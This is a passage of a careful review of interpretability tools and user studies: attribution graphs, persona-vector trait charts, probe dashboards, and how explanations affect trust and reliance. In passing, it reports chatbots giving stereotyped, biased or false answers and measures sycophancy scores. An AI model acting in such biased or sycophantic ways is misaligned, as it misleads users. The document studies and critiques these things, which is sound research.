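Attribution graphs are more crowded than feature pages, and they leave more of the evidence for a label out of sight. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the open-source software that Neuronpedia uses to make these graphs. The interface has four panes. The first shows the whole graph for a prompt. When the user clicks a node, the second lists the nodes that affect it most and those it affects most, and the third shows the passages that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes. The fourth shows a smaller diagram that the user builds by pinning nodes from the full graph.

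Users see a label as soon as they hover over a node, but they have to click and read more to check it. The file format encourages this imbalance, because Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires a label for every node but has no field for the label's author (a person or a language model), date or score. Fields for the graph's creator, date and generation settings are optional.

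The format allows extra fields, so it would be easy to add each label's labeller and score. Showing them in the interface is harder when a graph has hundreds of nodes. The interface could show both on hover and use a different outline to mark labels that nobody has scored.

### Error nodes and completeness

The features in these graphs come from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the output of one of the network's processing steps from its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, and Neuronpedia now hosts them. When they replaced these steps in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the modified model's next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match might be better on easier text.

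A graph of a stand-in model is not much use if the stand-in often gives a different answer from the original. For each prompt, the software therefore adds back the difference between what the transcoder predicted and what the network actually produced. This correction forces the stand-in's output to match the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

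The correction appears in the graph as error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in, because the method can't explain where the error came from. The explanation stops when a path back from the answer reaches one. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from error nodes.

Two scores summarise the problem. The software first makes all the arrow weights positive and rescales them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. If A is the table of these weights, the total influence along paths of every length is

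B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that the graph can trace all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score gives partial credit: it is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged so that influential nodes count for more.

In an invented graph, 70% of the influence on the answer comes from one feature and 30% from an error node. The feature gets 60% of its input from a word in the prompt and 40% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. The completeness score gives the answer a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.7, so it is (0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6) / 1.7, or about 0.66. The same graph therefore counts as 42% or 66% explained, depending on which score is used.

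The two scores can also differ widely in practice. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to many later layers, with a set of simpler transcoders that each cover one layer. Completeness was nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement score fell from 0.61 to 0.37. Neuronpedia launched its graphs with single-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. The figures come from another model and may not apply to Gemma, but they are a good reason to show both scores. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* retrieves both through Neuronpedia's API, so the site already has them.

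Anthropic wrote in its software announcement, *Open source circuit tracing* (2025), that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. The two scores measure how much a graph reveals of the stand-in model's steps, but neither tests whether the original model takes the same steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the simpler transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder put them all in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up its answer over several layers, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge it might, the shorter graph hides this.

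Some influences do not appear in the graphs, even as errors. The standard method holds the network's attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. In a graph of how the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly through attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced graphs with attention nodes for one model. In graphs without these nodes, a missing arrow may only mean that the method does not capture the connection.

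### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the tool prunes it to the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the answer. The cutoff is a setting that the user can change. For another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report the effect of four cutoffs on the same graph:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
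| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score here counts pruned nodes as errors. The 27-node graph is the neatest, but it also leaves out the most. Showing the score beside the slider would let users see it fall as they simplify the graph.

Pruning follows a rule, but the next step is manual. Users group nodes that seem to do the same job into a supernode and name it. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the software's official page, explains that users do this by holding a key and clicking a few times. There are good reasons to group nodes. In the acronym graph, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters for the answer. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

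But a group's name can hide what is in it. One supernode for the basketball player Michael Jordan includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". The researchers reasonably included it because it plays a relevant part on this prompt, and they say so. Someone who sees only a box with the player's name would not guess that the feature is there.

A feature's description can also get more specific at each step. According to Lin, an older method described feature 5,943 at layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The newer method, which uses the words the feature promotes, labeled it "cities". In a graph that Hanna and colleagues published for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", what appears to be the same feature belongs to a group called "capital cities / say a capital city". Each name may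 be the best one for its purpose, but the last describes this prompt more than it describes the feature.

The link to that graph sets the pruning threshold to 0.6 and pins 26 nodes, 19 of them in five named groups. Anyone who follows it therefore starts with a diagram that somebody has already interpreted. The full graph is still available, but readers have to choose to explore it.

The final, simplified diagrams have no completeness score. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because they often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". Readers also have to judge for themselves whether the groups of nodes make sense. That may work for researchers with time to open every node, but for other users the tool could show how many nodes the diagram leaves out, how much influence those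 nodes have and who named the groups.

### Interventions from the graph

Since August 2025, Neuronpedia users have been able to run intervention experiments from the graph. In the Dallas example, the hypothesis is that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Lin reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) that suppressing the Texas group changed the answer to Albany, the capital of New York, and suppressing the "capital" group changed it to "Texas". He calls these results strong evidence for the hypothesis but not proof.

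Hanna and colleagues extended the test by multiplying the Texas features by −4 and raising features for California to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. These numbers would make a good caption if it included the multipliers.

Results can also fit a hypothesis imperfectly. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading too much into such patterns. A display that showed only the first experiment would make the explanation seem to fit the results better than it does.

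The display should also show how settings were chosen. For the acronym prompt, the researchers tried interventions over different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect on the answer. This is a sensible way to find where a feature acts, but it makes the effect look larger than it would with a range chosen in advance. The caption should therefore state how many ranges they tried.

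More systematic checks partly support the graphs. The influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the stand-in and the original, the results were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged quickly over further layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore probably more reliable than long ones, although both are drawn with the same arrows.

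### The warning in the NLA viewer

The first screen of Neuronpedia's NLA viewer invites visitors to "analyze the model's thoughts". It offers two models, each with its layer number, and ready-made examples such as poetry planning and a secret word. Below the space for the description, Neuronpedia warns that NLAs can produce unexpected or incorrect explanations and links to a page on their limitations.

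The warning is in the right place, but "can produce" makes the problem sound occasional. Given the high rates of unsupported claims described earlier, a warning such as "Most specific details in these descriptions are wrong or unsupported" would fit the evidence better.

Visitors can partly check a description by editing the conversation. Neuronpedia gives the example of changing "cat" to "dog" in the model's reply and asking for a new description of that word. If the new description mentions dogs, the NLA is responding to the text. This is a useful test of the NLA, but it edits the input rather than the activation, so it is not evidence that the model used what the description mentions.

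### How data scientists read charts of a model

In the most detailed study of practitioners, *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) looked at data scientists using a simpler kind of tool, charts that show how much each input contributes to a prediction. They first interviewed six people at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then planted such problems in 1994 census data and watched eleven data scientists explore a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000.

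Six participants used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so that its charts show the model itself. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs of a more complicated model. All of them received a printed tutorial, and the researchers asked questions that pointed towards each problem:

| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
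|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not fit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to guide improvements | 8 |
| Missing ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| The same information included twice | 3 |
| Working hours split into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under several names | 1 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7. The researchers had replaced ages only in the records of high earners, which produced an obvious spike at 38. One participant saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

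Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. But two participants made little use of the tools because the charts explained less than they had expected. One of them complained that different charts used different scales. Many of the other participants did not notice this and misjudged how much each input contributed.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and tools. For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the input names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw these nonsensical charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to the content. But they were no less confident that they understood the charts, and no less willing to deploy the model. Few people in any group voiced suspicions. Across the survey, only 18%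 gave the model a low rating for deployment, and 14% were neutral.

The survey also asked what the charts' axes meant. Only 5.6% of respondents could accurately explain the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the axis at all, and many of the rest repeated its title. Feature pages have the same weakness, since "1.46" beside the word "Pages" means little without an explanation. Neuronpedia's explanations appear when visitors hover over a question mark, so they help only visitors who realise they need one.

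Some results were more encouraging. Participants who were more confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and found the work less demanding. Participants with more machine learning experience tended to read the charts more accurately and give lower ratings for deployment. One participant refused to recommend the model because the display had no confidence interval or overall test score, which suggests that some practitioners look for evidence that a display leaves out.

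The observations of eleven people show how misreadings happen, but not how common they are. The survey's random assignment allows a fair comparison of normal and nonsensical charts, but it had no group without charts, so it can't establish whether the tools made people more confident. The researchers also note that a longer study might have found different behaviour. A data scientist who has spent less than an hour with an unfamiliar dataset is in a different position from a researcher who has worked with feature pages for months.

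A project at Northeastern University is closer to today's tools. *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) describes a plan to interview researchers who work with mechanistic interpretability, or might do so, about their projects and difficulties. The interviews were to last 15 to 30 minutes, and the sheet contains no results. Interviews this short could reveal which fields in a tool's interface researchers look for and which they have learned to distrust. Measuring how much a label score or a null baseline changes their judgement would take an experiment that shows it to only some of them.

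## Experiments that show model internals to non-experts

Several research teams have tested displays of a chatbot's internals on people who don't work in interpretability. They put the display beside an ordinary chat window, or built a tutorial around it, then measured trust, understanding or behaviour. Two of the studies also measured how accurately people judge a chatbot, but both used the tool's own scores as the correct answers.

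### A dashboard of guesses about the user

Chatbots can answer the same question differently for different kinds of people. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that shows users estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Probes derive these estimates from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta.

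Training the probes required conversations with users whose attributes were known. The researchers had two language models write 13,900 of them, each with an imaginary user. To take a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and applies a probe to the activation x at its last token:

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩)

Here θ is the list of weights the probe has learned, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on invented conversations held out from training.

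The dashboard shows the top category for each attribute with a percentage, and users can click to see the other categories. The percentage is the output of a probe trained on invented conversations, though Chen and colleagues describe it as the chatbot's confidence. The 19 people in their study were harder to classify than the invented conversations. After six turns, the top category for age, gender and education was right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. A later version could show these accuracy figures beside the percentages.

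Users can also "pin" an attribute, for example by setting gender to male. The software then steers the model at ten layers with directions from a second set of probes, because directions from the first set changed the answers less reliably. The percentage and the button beside it therefore use different directions in the network, although a user would reasonably assume that the button sets whatever the percentage measures.

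Pinning can substantially change the chatbot's answers. In one test, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, it said no direct flights were available.

Most participants were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with the chat alone, one with the dashboard, and one with the dashboard and its controls. They filled in questionnaires only after the chat-only task and the task with the controls, so the ratings can't separate the effect of seeing the estimates from the effect of being able to change them.

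### From a system prompt to a chart of traits

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a display that describes the chatbot instead of its user. Participants wrote a system prompt, or instructions that set a chatbot's character, for a companion that offers emotional support. The tool then predicted eight traits, including empathy, sycophancy, toxicity and hallucination, from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model.

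Each prediction relies on a persona vector, a direction in activation space that separates answers with a trait from answers with its opposite. For empathy, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for compassion and the other for detachment. It also wrote 40 questions about situations such as a friend losing a job. Llama answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 answers, and another language model removed those that didn't express the intended trait. The researchers averaged the activations over each remaining answer and then over each group:

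b = mean(empathetic answers) − mean(detached answers)

The result, b, is the persona vector. To score a new system prompt, the tool takes the activation a at the prompt's final token and measures how far it extends along b, which is called a projection:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

These scores have different ranges for different traits, so the tool rescales them. Haiku wrote further prompts to push each trait to its extremes. The tool divides positive scores by the highest score these prompts produced and negative scores by the size of the lowest. Suppose the extremes for empathy are 4 and −2 (invented numbers). A score of 1 then becomes "25% empathetic" and a score of −1 becomes "50% unempathetic", although both are equally far from zero. The percentage compares a score with the most extreme one that Haiku's prompts happened to produce in that direction. It is not a probability or a share of replies.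 Shorter prompts also produced larger scores than longer prompts with the same meaning.

Users see the result as a sunburst chart, a circle with a wedge for each of 16 traits (the eight traits and their opposites). Longer wedges mean higher scores, and an inner ring marks desirable traits in green, harmful ones in red and neutral ones in grey. Hovering over a wedge shows a short description and the percentage. Each wedge widens as it extends, so doubling a score more than doubles the coloured area.

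The scores tracked a trait's strength much better for some traits than for others. Haiku wrote 25 test prompts for each trait at five levels of strength, and the researchers fitted a straight line between level and score. The table gives R², the share of variation the line accounts for, and what it would mean for someone estimating a prompt's level from its score. Always guessing the middle level would give a typical (root mean square) error of 1.41 levels.

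| Trait | R² | Typical error, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 | about 0.93 |
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.45 to 0.73 |

The hallucination score is hardly better than a guess, yet its wedge has a percentage like any other and no sign of uncertainty. Hallucination and sycophancy are among the three traits with the weakest scores, and also among the three that the researchers included for safety reasons. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose to read the layer with the highest average R² on the same prompts. The test also compares the scores with the instructions in the prompts, not with what a chatbot wrote after receiving them.

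### Does a chart raise trust?

The 2025 study recruited 80 participants through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Before chatting with their companion chatbot for ten minutes, 42 participants saw the chart and the rest saw only a list of trait definitions. Afterwards, the chart group rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7 on average, and the other group rated theirs at 5.13 (p = .042). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart significantly increased trust.

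This evidence is weak. The result is one of ten comparisons between the groups' survey answers, and none of the other nine has a p-value below .15. If there were no real differences, at least one of ten independent tests would still reach p < .05 about 40% of the time. These ten comparisons overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to .005. The 95% interval for the difference in trust runs from about 0.02 to 0.92 points.

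The chart group was also slightly more trusting before anyone had seen the chart, though that difference could easily be chance (p = .193). The change in trust from before to after accounts for this initial difference, and it did not differ reliably between the groups (p = .437).

Even a real increase in trust would not clearly be good. Both groups ended up with similar chatbots, according to the tool's own scores, and people who had seen the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Karny and colleagues suggest that the chart builds trust by making the process visible, which could support informed consent. But people might trust a chatbot more just because it comes with a scientific-looking chart. A third group shown a chart of random scores would help distinguish these explanations, much as the shuffled charts did in the survey of data scientists described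 earlier.

The same team's next study suggests the opposite. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, assigned 246 people to no chart, a static chart or a chart that changed after every message. In the group without a chart, trust rose by 0.27 points (p = .014) and people's belief that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour rose by 0.41 points (p = .046). Neither rose significantly among people who saw a chart. The researchers take this as a sign that charts temper overconfidence. They may be right, but a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another don't establish that the groups differ, which would require comparing the changes directly.

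In the TalkTuner study, participants' trust depended on what they found. Ten of the 19 linked their trust to whether the dashboard described them correctly. Others trusted the chatbot less after using the controls to uncover stereotyped answers. One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male, and said it was as if a filter had been keeping information from her. She lost trust because of something the chatbot had done, which is the effect one would want from a transparency tool.

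A dashboard's accuracy about its user is separate from its accuracy about the network. One man's dashboard showed "female" while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, so the display was wrong about him but consistent with the answers he was getting. He might have trusted a separate program that guessed his gender from his messages, even though it would have revealed nothing about the chatbot.

### Grading people against the tool's own scores

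Participants in the 2025 study also predicted how strongly their chatbot would express each trait. Their predictions differed significantly from the tool's "actual" values for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more honesty and empathy, and less sycophancy, than the tool reported. Karny and colleagues conclude that users have inaccurate expectations of their own chatbots and need transparency tools.

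The "actual" values were the tool's rescaled scores, so part of the gap may come from the scale. Suppose a participant's rating for empathy converts to 60%, while the tool gives 30% because the prompt scored 1.2 and Haiku's most extreme prompt scored 4. If the most extreme prompt had scored only 2, the tool would have given 60%, matching the participant's rating. Correlations avoid this problem, and they were positive for all 15 traits. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, so participants had a fair idea of how empathetic their prompts were relative to other people's. The study's finding that people overestimated how factual their chatbots would be is based on the hallucination score, which had an R² of 0.34.

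The participants made these predictions before the chart appeared and didn't predict again afterward, so the study can't show whether the chart made anyone's predictions more accurate.

The 2026 study did measure this. It used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six traits, all with an R² of at least 0.90. Everyone first completed a session without a chart. In the second session, some participants saw a static chart based on the system prompt. Others saw a live one, with a panel that traced a chosen trait through the conversation. After ten minutes of chatting, participants rated the chatbot on each trait, and the researchers calculated

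error = √( (1/6) Σ (rating − score)² )

with ratings and scores both on a scale from −1 to 1. The main measure used each trait's average score over the conversation. Having either chart reduced the error by about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.36, p = .008), and the live chart did better than the static one (d = −0.32, p = .037). The live chart had no significant advantage when the researchers used the first or last score instead of the average.

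So people with a chart agreed more closely with numbers from the same source as the chart. When participants made predictions before the conversation, the chart was on the screen beside the rating form. Karny and colleagues argue that participants could not copy the answer to the later question, because they had to judge the whole conversation. But anyone who followed the live chart would tend to give an answer closer to the average of its readings, whether or not those readings were right. A tool that displayed made-up scores and then graded people against them could produce the same improvement. The study is good evidence that people can read such a chart and take it into account, but much weaker evidence that they understood the chatbot better.

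One participant asked a role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on getting into audiobook narration, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The tool's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the study counts the rating as a large error. The activations may have reflected a lack of empathy that didn't show in the text, or the score may measure something other than what people mean by empathy.

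Another participant's impression matched the tool's live score more closely. This person saw only the static chart, which showed slight empathy, but thought the model was "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The live score, which the participant could not see, had dropped to an average of −0.51 for much of the conversation.

The researchers asked people to rate the system prompts used to validate the scores, and on average the ratings were within about one point of the intended level on a ten-point scale. Nobody rated the chatbot's replies in the same way. Blind ratings of the transcripts would show whether outsiders' views were closer to the tool's scores or to the participant's judgment. It would also help to test whether a low empathy score predicts colder replies later in the conversation.

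### Comprehension with and without a comparison group

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a web application that explains analyses of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in plain language. One page shows a heatmap of how much each input token influenced the output. A second compares the prompt's activation with average activations for 120 kinds of task, such as naming capitals or translating into German. The third shows a circuit graph. On each page, a model that can process images writes an explanation from the chart and a summary of its data.

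Eighteen computer science undergraduates used all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was not significant (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the system lowered barriers for people with little experience.

The scores don't support that conclusion. The novices missed about half a question out of nine on average, so the test was too easy to reveal much of a gap. With only 18 people, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so there could still be a strong link between experience and score. Above all, nobody used ELIA without the written explanations. The students might have done just as well with the charts alone, or with help from the facilitator, whom they often asked for context.

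The study had no control group, but the same students rated every page, so the pages can be compared. They found the heatmap the hardest to use, with a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, and gave a three-dimensional map of tasks a median of 5 for clarity. These ratings are useful to a designer, although a clear map can be misleading.

ELIA also checks its own explanations. It splits each one into claims and marks them as verified or contradicted. Across all pages, it marked 628 of 667 claims (94%) as verified, but some of these marks are weak evidence that the claim is true. One explanation said the word "of" connected "capital" to "France" and ensured the answer "Paris". The checker marked this as verified because the word's average influence score, 0.15, was above a threshold of 0.08, which doesn't show that the word played that role. For a claim about what the model's early layers do,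 the checker's evidence was a general principle about early layers. Marking such claims as "verified" could mislead readers more than leaving them unmarked.

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to use either PatchLens or a comparison tool, Transformer Explainer, which is a widely used visual guide to how language models are built. PatchLens lets people experiment on a model with 70 billion parameters. It displays a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the word that the activation comes closest to when the software applies the model's final conversion step early, a technique called the logit lens. Dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another performs activation patching. In the tool's main example, dragging a cell from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the model's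 answer about the Colosseum from "Rome" to "Paris".

On average, PatchLens users answered 7.44 of 13 knowledge questions correctly, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so the study doesn't establish which tool teaches more. The two groups rated their own understanding about equally, at 3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer.

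Users' self-ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of nine topics with PatchLens and on one with Transformer Explainer. The comparison arbitrarily treats a rating of 3 out of 5 as equivalent to 50% correct, and Lincroft and colleagues present it as descriptive only. But PatchLens users also reported less mental effort, so the result still raises concern about tools that feel easier than they are.

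The test covered only what either tool could teach, so that it would be fair to both groups. It therefore left out the difference between information a model contains and information it uses, which patching is meant to demonstrate. The study can't show whether people read too much into a single successful patch. The display does little to prevent this, because "Paris" looks the same whether or not the effect would hold for other prompts. Lincroft and colleagues recommend stating such limits where the result appears, and acknowledge that PatchLens only partly does so.

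### What people did with the displays

A popular display doesn't necessarily change what people do. In the 2025 persona study, participants rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But they wrote about as many versions of their prompt as participants who didn't see the chart (1.64 against 1.58), and their final chatbots had similar traits. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable support chatbot. One participant noticed that the chart showed honesty as a low priority despite an explicit request for it, and the chatbot then presented false information. A task with a serious flaw to find would better test whether such warnings lead people to act.

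Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings on TalkTuner's dashboard. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days after he lowered his socioeconomic status on the dashboard. Chen and colleagues had not expected this kind of bias. A single pair of answers is weak evidence of bias, however, because a chatbot's answer can also change from one run to the next. The tool could generate several answers at each setting to show users whether the difference persists.

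Of the 32 people who used PatchLens, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. Part of the difference arises because PatchLens displays nothing until someone runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example. The tutorial also seems to have played a part. It included a test of whether the model has access to earlier conversations ("Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is"), and some participants rewrote this test with details of their own, such as a favourite pet.

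Some users also got stuck. One spent a long time on the drag-and-drop patching and doubted that it had ever worked. A researcher can learn from a patch that leaves the answer unchanged, but a beginner can't distinguish it from a broken tool. A message such as "The patch ran, and the answer stayed the same" would remove that doubt.

The reuse of the tutorial's prompts suggests an easy-to-make improvement to feature pages. Beside the "coffee" label, the page could offer a test sentence about a coffin and invite visitors to write others like it.

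## Experiments on why explanations raise confidence more than accuracy

The persona-chart studies graded people against the tool's own scores. A better test is to have people predict what a model will do and compare their predictions with what it does. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 students a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked how GPT-4 would answer a related question. In a later phase, the students also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. With explanations, mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

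These explanations are text that a model writes about its own answer, not readings of its activations. Most other experiments on unjustified confidence also use text or simple charts, so they apply to interpretability displays only by analogy. But they let researchers compare people's judgements with a known correct answer.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude towards a system whose behaviour is uncertain, and reliance is the choice to act on what the system produces. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes this distinction from human-factors research. One can change without the other. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links claims in a chatbot's answers about research papers to evidence. The 26 people who tested it trusted the chatbot less than when they used an ordinary interface, but neither their reliance on it nor their confidence changed reliably.

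Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Underreliance means rejecting correct outputs. Someone who accepts every output from a system that is right 80% of the time will be 80% accurate but have an overreliance of 100%.

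Calibration concerns people's confidence in their own answers. It is the agreement between how confident they are and how often they are right, and the simplest measure of a failure is

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

where N is the number of answers, p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone makes ten predictions with 90% confidence in each, and seven are right. Overconfidence is 20 points and the Brier score is 0.25, which the same person could have got by writing "50%" every time. Writing "70%" would have lowered it to 0.21.

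A person who reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is not overconfident on average, but their confidence gives no clue about which answers to check. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, measure how steeply accuracy rises with confidence, which captures whether confidence helps identify the answers to check.

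Hong and Roth's scale from 1 to 5 must be converted to probabilities to measure overconfidence. They told participants to choose 1 when they couldn't predict the answer at all, so 1 can reasonably stand for 50%. Overconfidence nearly doubled with explanations whether 5 stands for certainty or for 90%. It rose from about 16 percentage points to 29 if 5 stands for certainty, and from about 11 to 20 if 5 stands for 90%.

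### How much the self-explanations helped

Each phase had 700 guesses, so the gain of two percentage points is about 14 more correct guesses. If the guesses were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from roughly −3 to +7 points, which includes zero. Comparing each person's answers to the same question across phases could be more precise, but the gain would still be reliable only if at most about 50 of the 700 guesses had switched between right and wrong. The rise in confidence, however, is too large to be noise.

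The explanations may not have caused all of the rise, though. Participants always saw them in the second phase, when they had already practised. The guidelines also encouraged participants to quote the explanation when justifying a guess. They described it as the reasoning behind the follow-up answer, although GPT-4 had written it for the original question, so participants who believed the description had good reason to feel confident. Showing explanations first to half of the participants would have separated their effect from that of practice.

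Hong and Roth interpret the results more favourably, concluding that explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour by an amount that depends on the follow-up question. Accuracy rose by six points when the follow-up added facts to the original question and by four when it replaced a key term with a related one, but fell by two on follow-ups written by GPT-3.5. Participants' written reasons suggest that explanations help when they state a criterion that also applies to the new question. Explanations can also distract: one participant changed a correct prediction to a wrong one, reasoning that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

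The larger gains in the study came from language models that did the same task. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker judge model by about 31 points on average and that of a stronger one by about 15. The judges could decline to guess, but the scoring counted this as a wrong answer. In one set of questions, the weaker judge guessed on 57% of items without explanations and 91% with them, and was right on 84% and 88% of those guesses. Its overall accuracy rose by 33 points, mostly because it guessed more often. Counting each refusal as a coin flip would reduce the gain to about 16 points, which is still a real improvement. However, a judge model matched the human guesses only about 60% of the time, so its gains are weak evidence about people.

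### Visible reasoning and agreement with the AI

Many chatbots show some of the reasoning text they generate before answering. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether this text makes people defer to an AI when they have information it lacks. They had 752 people play hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined who deserved the job. The AI, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never received the personality fit rating. Participants saw it only in the last 20 of 40 rounds, after the researchers told them the AI didn't have it.

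In every round, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. With the extra rating available, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions. Agreement rose to 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with a version about three times as elaborate, and both differences from the group without reasoning are statistically reliable. Chen and colleagues measured reliance, although they describe the result as an increase in trust.

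The reasoning also seems to have made people's own knowledge less useful to them. Learning the personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points in the group that saw no reasoning, 16.2 in the group that saw brief reasoning and 15.0 in the group that saw extensive reasoning. Part of the difference may instead be because the groups that saw reasoning had less room to improve. They did slightly better in the first 20 rounds, when nobody had the rating and agreeing with the AI was a good strategy.

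Reasoning text can also help people recognise right answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics exam questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw something different beside the answer:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
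|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
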